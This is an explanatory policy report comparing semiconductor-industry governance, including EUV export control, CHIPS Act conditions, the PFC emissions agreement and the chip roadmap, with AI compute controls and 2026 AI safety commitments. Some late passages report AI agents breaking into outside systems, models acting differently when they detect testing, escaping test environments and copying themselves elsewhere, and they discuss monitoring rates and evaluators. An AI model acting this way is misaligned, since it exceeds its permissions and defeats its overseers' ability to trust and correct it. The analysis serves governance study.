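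ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch government control over who could make the most advanced chips. In 2019, after American officials lobbied against the sale of an EUV machine to China, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship it lapse. Chinese companies still cannot buy one. The founders of EUV LLC did not plan this restriction. VerWey thinks that the American decisions to exclude Japan and bind ASML came from worries about taxpayers' money, with little thought of controlling the technology later. The chokepoint took two decades to appear, and the United States had to ask another government to use it. Both problems could also limit a similar chokepoint for AI safety.

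### Strings on the CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States. A company that took the money had to promise not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. It also had to promise not to do joint research on sensitive technology with companies the government considered a security concern. If it broke either promise, the government could demand the whole grant back. Companies that received more than $150 million had to share some of their profits if profits ran well above forecast.

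The limit on expansion was easier to enforce than ASML's parts quota because a chip plant is hard to hide, and the Commerce Department paid the grants in stages and knew how much to reclaim. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in China, had the most to lose. The South Korean government asked for a looser limit, and both companies eventually accepted the grants.

A government can still drop enforceable terms when it needs the company. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned most of Intel's remaining grants into shares, a stake worth about $10 billion (insideHPC, *Taking on ASML*, 2025). The deal cancelled the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Intel was the only American company making leading-edge processors in its own plants, so a threat to take back the money would not have been very believable.

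The government used shares again in December 2025. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and research agency, signed a non-binding letter offering up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. In return, the department would receive $150 million in shares. xLight hopes to install its lasers in ASML's machines, so the United States may again pay for research that a Dutch company brings to market. The shares would give taxpayers part of the profit, but unlike ASML's promises in 1999, they do not by themselves oblige anyone to build or buy anything in America.

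### When a firm accepts a condition

A firm will accept a condition as long as access under that condition is worth more to it than its best alternative. A gatekeeper can therefore impose a burden no larger than the difference between what access is worth to the firm and what the alternative is worth.

Suppose an AI developer wants to rent a large cluster for a year. The cloud company will rent it only to developers that test their models and protect them against theft. Meeting these conditions would cost this developer $0.5 billion in staff, computing time and delay. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars.

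| | It cannot get new chips elsewhere | It can get them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year on the cluster | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Value of the best alternative | 1.0 (its own older chips) | 4.7 (a slightly slower cluster with no safety terms) |
| Most that the terms could cost before it refuses | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| What it does when the terms cost 0.5 | Accepts and is 3.5 better off | Refuses, because accepting would leave it 0.2 worse off |

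The cluster is worth the same to the developer in both cases, but the cloud company has more than 13 times as much bargaining power in the first.

A developer may accept the terms and then break them. The developer without an alternative saves $0.5 billion by skipping the tests, but loses $4 billion if the cloud company finds out at once and cuts it off. Skipping them therefore loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is above one in eight. If the cloud company finds out only halfway through the year, the developer loses $2 billion, and the chance must be above one in four to make cheating unprofitable. Once the year is over, the cloud company has nothing left to withhold, so even certain discovery would not deter a developer that never expects to rent from it again.

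ASML gave up almost nothing in 1999 by promising to meet a parts quota, because the quota would not apply for years. By then ASML already had the technology, so it had nothing to lose by breaking the promise. Intel's case shows that the gatekeeper's alternatives also matter, since a government that cannot do without a company gains little from the right to punish it.

The test does not apply to Nikon and Canon, because the government offered them no terms to accept. A nationality rule can keep a company out, but it gives the company no reason to change its behaviour, since doing so would not get it in.

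### Who could set terms for AI compute

Compute is easier to control than most other inputs to an AI model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A supplier can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips can be counted and their computing power measured. Very few companies make them. Belfield points out that each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies.

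Four kinds of gatekeeper could use this to demand safety commitments:

| Gatekeeper | What it could observe | Penalty it could impose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers, such as Nvidia | Who orders chips and how many, but little about their use after delivery | Refuse the next order or stop technical support | It loses sales, and some large customers design their own chips |
| Cloud providers | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses, and how long and hard they run | Suspend the account within hours | It loses revenue, and a competitor may take the customer |
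| Export licensers | The buyer, the destination, the owner, and anything that the licence requires the parties to report | Refuse a licence, impose fines or bring criminal charges | They have no hold over a developer that uses chips in their own country |
| Public funders | Whatever the grant agreement lets them inspect | Stop payments or computing time, or reclaim a grant | The largest developers can do without the money |

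Cloud providers are in the best position to act quickly. If a customer runs 20,000 chips at full power for three months, the provider can guess that it is training a large model. But the provider can't tell from chip use whether the model deceives its users or could help someone make a weapon. Belfield describes a check for secret training runs in which an auditor sends random chips a mathematical challenge, and a chip that answers late may be doing undeclared work. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but nothing about the model. To apply a safety condition, the provider would have to rely on an evaluator with access to the model.

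Cloud providers also have the most to lose by being strict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers that rent from them, so cutting off a customer could reduce both their rental revenue and the value of their investment. A large developer often uses several providers, which puts it in the second column of the earlier example. If only one provider imposes the terms, the developer moves its work, but if all of them do, its best alternative falls from $4.7 billion to perhaps $1 billion, and it becomes worth accepting terms it would have refused. An agreement among competing cloud companies to turn away the same customers would raise antitrust questions, which a legal requirement on all of them would mostly avoid.

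Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if it accepts oversight. At first, the company would have to notify the government of large runs and report its security measures and test results. Later, it might have to submit to audits of its data centres and get permission before training or releasing a model. A treaty would extend the scheme abroad by banning sales of the best chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

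An AI developer would depend on whoever controls its access to compute for longer than ASML depended on its gatekeeper. ASML needed the laboratories' knowledge once, but a developer needs compute to train its next model and to serve its customers every day. A developer that owns its clusters is less dependent. Google, for example, owns its clusters and also designs its own chips. Only a government, or perhaps a chip manufacturer such as TSMC, could put much pressure on such a developer.

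Strict terms could also drive developers to other sources. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute encourage smuggling, evasion and the growth of separate supply chains. They also note that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. In the example, both changes would make the alternative more valuable and weaken the gatekeeper's bargaining position.

### What the US chip rules require

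The US government already attaches conditions to AI chips, mainly to keep computing power from China's armed forces and intelligence services. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system and let buyers and countries acquire large clusters if they accepted "safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's baseline security obligations for approved data centres and its new controls on exporting the weights of closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

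Individual deals took its place for a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Under a rule of January 2026, the department would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, checks on customers, safeguards on remote access and testing by an independent American laboratory. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that the laboratory confirms the chips' technical capabilities, so the requirement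 is not an AI safety test. The rule also requires exporters to name remote users linked to China or six other countries, and restricts transfers of model weights.

Chinese companies may also have bought some of Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told exporters that they need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. But Chinese developers could still rent chips.

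The bureau tried to close that route in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the seller knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The bureau will consider each application on its merits. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A centre that begins serving such companies later also needs a licence. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media.

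According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed and precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running all year at 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips could do about half the calculations usually estimated for training GPT-4. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected centres without any of the centres needing a licence. That would be enough for many experiments, but linking the centres for one large training run would be slow and could make the limit apply to their combined total.

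The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

The conditions described here concern who gets the computing power, where it is and how well its owner protects it, and none makes access to chips depend on model safety. A Chinese developer with excellent safety tests needs the same licence as one with none, and an American developer can rent a cluster at home without showing the bureau any tests. In this respect the November rule resembles EUV LLC's treatment of Nikon and Canon. It may slow Chinese developers down, but it doesn't encourage them to make their models safer, and it gives them a strong reason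 to buy or build chips that Washington does not control.

The bureau could in principle make a licence depend on a model evaluation, since it decides these cases individually. That would reach some foreign developers but miss the leading American ones. A public funder or cloud provider could reach more of the American developers by releasing compute in monthly blocks, each after an independent evaluator had confirmed that the developer was keeping its commitments. The monthly checks would catch a breach while much of the year's compute was still unreleased. The prospect of renewal would add to the penalty for a breach caught late. In the earlier example, a developer caught in the last week of its contract would lose almost nothing from that year, but it would lose $4 billion if it had counted on renting the cluster for another year on the same terms.

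Even then, the developer could move its trained models to a cloud with no safety terms, where running them would take far fewer chips than training them did.

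## Safety and environmental commitments among chipmakers

Chipmakers have sometimes promised to limit their harm to others without a gatekeeper forcing them to. In 1999 the industry associations of the main chip-producing countries set a joint target for cutting emissions of some very powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2010 they had beaten it by a wide margin. American chipmakers also promised to phase out solvents that researchers had linked to miscarriages among plant workers. AI companies made safety promises in the autumn of 2026, but these are much harder to check than an emissions target.

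### A joint target for greenhouse gases

Chip plants use fluorine-rich gases called perfluorinated compounds (PFCs) to etch patterns and to clean the machines that deposit new layers. An electric discharge breaks the gas apart, releasing fluorine that eats away unwanted material, but some of the gas escapes intact. Over a century, these gases warm the climate on average 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

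EPA and American chipmakers began working together to reduce these emissions in 1996. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, where the chip industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan meet, announced a goal of cutting members' emissions to at least 10 percent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. The members agreed on separate terms for Korean and Taiwanese companies because, as EPA explains, those companies had used almost none of these gases in 1995.

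The goal of cutting emissions to 10 percent below their 1995 level by 2010 was ambitious because the industry was growing fast. A chart in EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) uses a growth rate of 16 percent a year. At that rate, emissions without controls would have reached 9.3 times (1.16¹⁵) the 1995 level by 2010. To reach 0.9 times that level instead, members had to prevent about 90 percent of those emissions.

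Companies usually calculate these emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. For each gas, a plant multiplies four numbers:

gas used × share that leaves the machine intact × share that exhaust treatment fails to destroy × warming potential

Purchase records give the first number, and engineers can measure the next two by testing each type of machine. Multiplying the result by the gas's warming potential gives the weight of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect. A company can then add up its emissions of different gases, and an association can combine its members' totals.

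The council reported a single pooled figure, the year's emissions divided by the baseline year's. A chart from Japan's Ministry of the Environment plots this figure against the target and the level expected without controls. Companies did not have to tell competitors how much gas they used, which might have revealed something about their output or processes. But the goal applied to associations, not individual companies, so the total could conceal a company's failure to act. If eight of ten companies with equal baseline emissions cut theirs by 40 percent and the other two raised theirs by 40 percent, the pooled figure would still fall by 24 percent.

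The US industry association announced in Silicon Semiconductor's *Industry exceeds emissions targets* that its members' emissions fell by 32 percent. Even if the industry grew by only 8 percent a year, that would mean they prevented nearly 80 percent of the emissions expected without controls.

Some of the fall may have come from production moving to plants that the council did not count. EPA noted that production was shifting to China, Malaysia and Singapore in the early 2000s, when the council still excluded plants that its members ran outside their home regions. The council added those plants in its 2011 goals for 2020, which Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals* describes. Members also promised to use the best available methods in every new plant.

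The 2011 goals replaced the cap on total emissions with a target to cut emissions per square centimetre of wafer by 30 percent. This target doesn't penalise companies for growing, but it is a weaker commitment because total emissions can still rise. If wafer area grew by 60 percent while emissions per square centimetre fell by 30 percent, total emissions would rise by 12 percent. European chipmakers still cut their total emissions by 42 percent between 2010 and 2020, according to Electronic Specifier.

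### Cheap substitutes and expected rules

Much of the reduction came from replacing older machine-cleaning gases, such as hexafluoroethane, with nitrogen trifluoride, a change that also suited the companies. Nitrogen trifluoride is a stronger greenhouse gas per kilogram, but very little of it passes through the process intact. Typically, about 60 of every 100 kilograms of hexafluoroethane do so, compared with about 2 kilograms of nitrogen trifluoride in the newer cleaning systems. Given the gases' warming potentials of 11,100 and 16,100, these amounts are equivalent to about 666 tonnes of carbon dioxide for hexafluoroethane and 32 tonnes for nitrogen trifluoride.

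The new systems also cleaned faster, so machines spent more of their time making chips. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* mentions that the partnership with American companies looked for technologies that both reduced emissions and improved production.

Chipmakers also took steps that did not pay for themselves. Semiconductor Digest gives the widespread adoption of exhaust treatment as the other main reason for the fall in emissions, and a device that destroys waste gas costs money without improving the chips. Emissions from etching were also harder to cut than those from chamber cleaning, and EPA thought considerable work remained before companies could cut them economically.

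Companies probably accepted some of these costs to avoid regulation. In December 1997, 16 months before the council announced its goal, governments included PFCs in the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases. European chipmakers later publicised their record while the European Union was reviewing its law on fluorinated gases. In the United States, a federal reporting programme now tracks emissions plant by plant. The companies had both good substitutes and a reason to fear new rules, so it is unclear from this case whether either alone would have been enough.

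Rivals could also share environmental research without helping each other make better chips. In 1996 the National Science Foundation and an industry research fund set up a centre for cleaner chipmaking at the University of Arizona (NSF, *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 1996). ISMI, a SEMATECH subsidiary, later surveyed chipmakers and their suppliers on ways to cut PFC emissions and published the results in *Reduction of Perfluorocompound (PFC) Emissions* (2005).

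### Solvents and miscarriages

In the 1980s, the light-sensitive film that chipmakers spread on wafers often came dissolved in an ethylene-based glycol ether. In 1988 the epidemiologist Harris Pastides and colleagues reported a higher risk of miscarriage among women who worked in the rooms where chips were made. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, then paid for a much larger study but left university researchers to design and conduct it. They spent three years and $3.8 million studying 15,000 workers at 14 companies, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*.

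Hammond, Lasley and colleagues studied both past pregnancies and new ones that occurred during the study. Women in fabrication rooms had 1.43 times the miscarriage risk of other workers among past pregnancies and 1.25 times among new ones, though neither result was strong enough to rule out chance. Among past pregnancies, the risk also rose steadily with exposure to the solvents, which is more convincing evidence that the solvents were the cause.

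The industry association responded by promising that its members would speed up their efforts to phase out these solvents. IBM pledged to remove them from its chip production worldwide by 1995. *American chipmakers had a toxic problem. Then they outsourced it*, a magazine feature, describes both promises. IBM's was much easier to check because it allowed no use of the solvents at any IBM chip plant after the deadline. An inspector with the company's purchase records could have seen whether IBM kept its pledge, but could not have tested a promise to speed up in the same way.

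Less harmful solvents were available, as with the cleaning gases. The companies also had more to lose by doing nothing, because the people at risk were their own employees, who could sue them.

The American companies' promises did less for workers elsewhere because they did not bind the foreign manufacturers that were taking over much of the work. The feature questions whether the safer practices followed production to cheaper countries. *Semiconductor Industry Health Study in Taiwan* (Chen, 2012) reported that women with likely exposure to glycol ethers took longer to become pregnant than women without it.

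### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The table compares the gas agreement with the main AI safety commitments of autumn 2026.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas agreement, 1999 | Total emissions 10 percent below the baseline by 2010 | Industry associations, using members' figures | No penalty, but a greater risk of regulation |
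| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls on frontier models, with audits and board oversight | An internal team, an outside auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | No penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing and shared warnings of incidents | National authorities where they have standards, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No penalty of its own |
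| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, from October 2026 | Continuing inside access for outside experts | The evaluators | Possible publication of the findings |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again, and an independent board committee is to make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, Mascellino reports.

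The Accord initially had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. A company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

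The Accord also leaves open who may audit and what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality. For example, an audit firm might help design a developer's controls and then give them a good report. Desai identifies a real gap, but also runs a company that sells AI audits and so would gain from stricter rules.

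*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the Accord already followed several of its practices. An AI company could therefore comply with much of the Accord without changing what it does. The gas agreement also built on work already under way, but its members still had to reduce emissions that would otherwise have risen fast.

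President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Accord's text mentions possible future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but Trump opposes new federal legislation. The AI companies therefore have less reason than the chipmakers had to expect national rules if they fail. Lawsuits may put more pressure on them. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

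French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris declaration and the White House Accord, and no Chinese developer signed either.

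The developers that signed in Paris promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. An inspector could test such a mechanism, which makes this one of the easier promises to check. Their promise to support outside evaluation is much looser. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it already complies.

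The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The promise adds little in a country without such standards. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the text on the Canadian prime minister's website omits the word. Neither version makes anyone responsible for verification. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

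### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outside experts can study this material and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

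An early report under this arrangement shows how much that power matters. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said the removed evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

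Chipmakers could prove they were cutting emissions by publishing a single combined figure, which revealed almost nothing about how they made chips. METR had no comparable figure to publish, and the evidence that would best convince an outsider was also valuable to Anthropic's rivals. SEMATECH's members similarly found that their most useful manufacturing knowledge was the hardest to share.

OpenAI announced in mid-November that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

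In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's right to publish partly answers the objection about authority, because Anthropic would attract suspicion if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal powers over the banks they inspect. A heavier penalty would have to come from a government or a company that controlled something Anthropic needs, such as compute.

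### Why AI safety has no equivalent of a tonne of gas

A tonne of a given gas does the same damage wherever it escapes, so one chipmaker's cut can offset another's increase. AI risks do not cancel out this way. If four developers become much more careful and a fifth loses control of a dangerous model, the public still suffers the accident, even if the industry's average has improved. A pooled target would therefore suit AI badly, and each developer would have to meet the standard itself.

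AI models are also dangerous in several ways, and no measure puts those dangers on one scale as global warming potential does for greenhouse gases. If a new model refuses more requests for help with biological weapons than the old one but breaks out of its test environment more often, whether it is safer overall depends on how much weight someone gives each risk. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries, and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Most of the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can check whether better scores mean fewer disasters.

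Some industries use agreed categories instead of a single number. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of nuclear safety, where a standard incident scale lets operators and governments understand an event quickly without arguing over terms. AI incidents are harder to classify because one kind can turn into another. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems.

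Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. Chipmakers had less of this problem, because every tonne of gas they kept out of the air reduced warming a little. AI developers don't know how much caution would prevent a disaster, and a developer that expects the others to do too little may decide that its own effort would be wasted.

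A few narrower duties come closer to the gas agreement. The White House Accord asks companies to make sure that their models do not break into other systems, and a company can count the times they do. Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Mascellino. But a count of incidents depends on how hard the company looks. Suppose one developer monitors 90 percent of its agents' work and finds 18 break-ins, while another monitors 30 percent and finds nine. The second appears twice as safe. If break-ins are equally common in the work that nobody monitors, the estimates are

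18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 break-ins for the first developer

9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 break-ins for the second

The developer that reported fewer break-ins probably had more of them. A target based only on the reported number would reward it for monitoring less. A chip plant couldn't lower its emissions figure by monitoring less, because the calculation started from the amount of gas it had bought. An AI agreement would therefore need to set a minimum share of work for each developer to monitor before anyone compared the counts. Even then, agents might be more likely to misbehave in work they expected nobody to monitor.

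Deadlines are simpler to check. Developers could promise to warn each other within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, and an evaluator could compare the times of discovery and warning. The Paris Call includes a request for timely sharing but no deadline. Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, because otherwise each could classify its own incidents as minor.

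Mengesha proposes checking whether developers act as they said they would. Each developer would file plans with a public authority, setting out what it would do in specific emergencies and what evidence would trigger that response. A developer might, for instance, promise to suspend a model within a day if the model copied itself to an outside computer. It could also put up money that it would lose if it failed to act in that emergency. An independent panel would choose the scenarios and decide how to judge the plans. However, developers would still write their own triggers and could set them so high that they never had to act.

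## Agreeing on the pace of progress

From 1992 to 2016, competing chipmakers helped to write a public roadmap of the technical targets their industry expected to reach and when. It was the closest they came to agreeing openly on the pace of progress, and it probably helped them go faster. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on capability that AI developers would not pass until they could monitor their models better. The proposal looks similar to the roadmap but has the opposite aim. Chipmakers wanted to reach their targets early, whereas AI developers would be tempted to quietly exceed a limit, so the two arrangements could fail in different ways.

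### How the roadmap worked

American engineers were drawing up technical schedules for chips before SEMATECH existed. Two former SEMATECH leaders, cited by CSIS, say the consortium grew largely out of roadmap workshops held before and during its first year. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association brought together people from companies, universities and government to write a national roadmap, which they revised in 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first international edition came out in 1999. Full editions followed every two years, with lighter updates in between.

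Each edition looked about 15 years ahead. The authors worked in roughly this order:

1. A central committee set headline figures for each year, such as the width of the finest lines on a chip.
2. About a dozen working groups, each covering a field such as lithography, wiring or testing, worked out what machines and materials in their field would have to do to meet those figures.
3. The groups coloured each entry by how close the industry was to a solution. White meant that companies had one ready for manufacturing, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody did.
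4. The groups reconciled their tables, took comments at open meetings and published the result.

For example, the layers of a chip must line up to within about a third of the width of its finest lines. If the committee expected lines 130 nanometres wide in a given year, the lithography group would ask for alignment to about 45 nanometres by then. The measurement group would need instruments that could detect errors much smaller than that.

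Engineers called a column full of red entries a "red brick wall". Admitting to these gaps did the companies little harm, because a red entry didn't reveal what any one of them had tried. The red entries also showed suppliers and university researchers which problems companies would pay to have solved.

Companies that shared a list of problems could still all choose the same wrong solution. To keep shrinking chip patterns, SEMATECH supported lithography with 157-nanometre light, the method that later failed for Nikon. EUV lithography reached mass production many years later than the roadmap had forecast, and nobody faced a penalty for missing its dates.

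### Investing in step

A toolmaker needs years to develop a new machine, and a chip plant needs all its machines ready at about the same time. A lithography machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other companies have light-sensitive films that can hold the pattern and etching machines that can cut it. A common schedule let each supplier start work expecting the others to be ready too. CSIS quotes an industry veteran who called the international roadmap "perhaps the best road-mapping effort of all time".

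At the symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Gordon Moore said the industry had to move to 300-millimetre wafers in "lock step" because equipment makers could not afford to develop separate new generations of machines for the old size and the new one. But the schedule did not oblige chipmakers to buy the new machines. Some equipment makers built them before chipmakers were willing to use them, and then complained that SEMATECH had started the move too early.

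### Why a shared schedule became a race

With each generation, the finest lines on a chip became about 30 percent narrower, so roughly twice as many transistors fit into the same area. In the early roadmaps, a new generation was due every three years. The table shows the arrival dates forecast in successive editions for each generation, named by line width.

| Generation | 1994 edition | 1997 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
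|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 | – | – |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 | – |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2003 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nanometres (90 in the 2001 edition) | 2007 | 2006 | 2005 | 2004 |

Leading companies reached 350 nanometres in 1995, and each of the next three generations took them two years. By 2001 they were fitting about seven times as many transistors into the same area as in 1995, compared with nearly four times as many under the 1994 schedule. The economist Dale Jorgenson argued in 2001 that the shorter cycle caused computer prices to fall faster after 1995.

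The roadmap did not call for this acceleration. The 1994 edition allowed three years per generation just as companies began to take two, and the 1999 and 2001 editions projected a return to three. Companies had other reasons to hurry. The boom in personal computers gave Intel the money to build new plants sooner, AMD was competing with it for the same customers, and memory makers in South Korea and Taiwan were expanding fast.

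On the other hand, dozens of suppliers had to speed up together, which would have been hard without a common schedule. Anyone could read the roadmap, so there is no comparison group of chipmakers that lacked it. The roadmap more likely made the acceleration possible than started it.

The roadmap could also have unintentionally sped companies up by giving each one a date to beat. A chipmaker that met the published date would reach the market at the same time as everyone else, but one that arrived a year early could charge high prices until the others caught up. As the leaders ordered machines for earlier delivery, their suppliers brought their own plans forward, and the next edition of the roadmap moved the dates closer. Companies then tried to beat those dates too.

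The shared roadmap worked as long as several companies were racing for the same technology and depended on the same suppliers. By 2016, when the last international edition came out, only a handful of companies could still afford the most advanced plants. They could deal directly with their suppliers and had less reason to discuss their plans in public. The engineering society IEEE started a successor with a broader scope.

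### The 450-millimetre wafer

The roadmap also set a date for moving to an even larger wafer, but this time the industry never made the move. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they wanted to start moving to 450-millimetre wafers in 2012. In 2011 they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a consortium in Albany, supported by New York State, to develop and test the machines.

A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. Many machines treat a whole wafer at once, so chipmakers expected each chip to cost less. Part of the savings would come from buying fewer machines. Suppose a plant needs 100 etching machines for 300-millimetre wafers, and a machine for the larger size handles 80 percent as many wafers an hour. Each new machine then processes 1.8 times the area, and the plant needs only 56 of them. The toolmaker would have to charge 1.8 times as much per machine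 to earn the same revenue, and more to recover its development costs, but higher prices would reduce the chipmakers' savings.

Lithography offered even less of a gain, because the machines expose a wafer one small area at a time and take longer on a larger wafer. Toolmakers also remembered being left with 300-millimetre machines that nobody was ready to buy. They feared paying for another change that would mainly benefit their three largest customers.

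Those customers also had different interests. Shang-yi Chiang, who had led research at TSMC, later recalled advising the company against moving to 450-millimetre wafers. The move to 300 millimetres had helped TSMC leave smaller competitors behind, but at the larger size it would have faced only Intel and Samsung, which had far more engineers. ASML paused its work on 450-millimetre machines in late 2013, when its customers would no longer commit to a date. Intel also slowed down, and the consortium closed around the end of 2016.

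Chipmakers had met or beaten many of the roadmap's other dates because each wanted the advance regardless of what the others did. Switching to the larger wafer made sense only if nearly all of them switched together, and a published date was not enough to make them do so. A limit on AI progress would be even harder to keep, since each developer could gain by breaking it while the others complied.

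### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

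OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a vast amount of text. To test it afterwards, they give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

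loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

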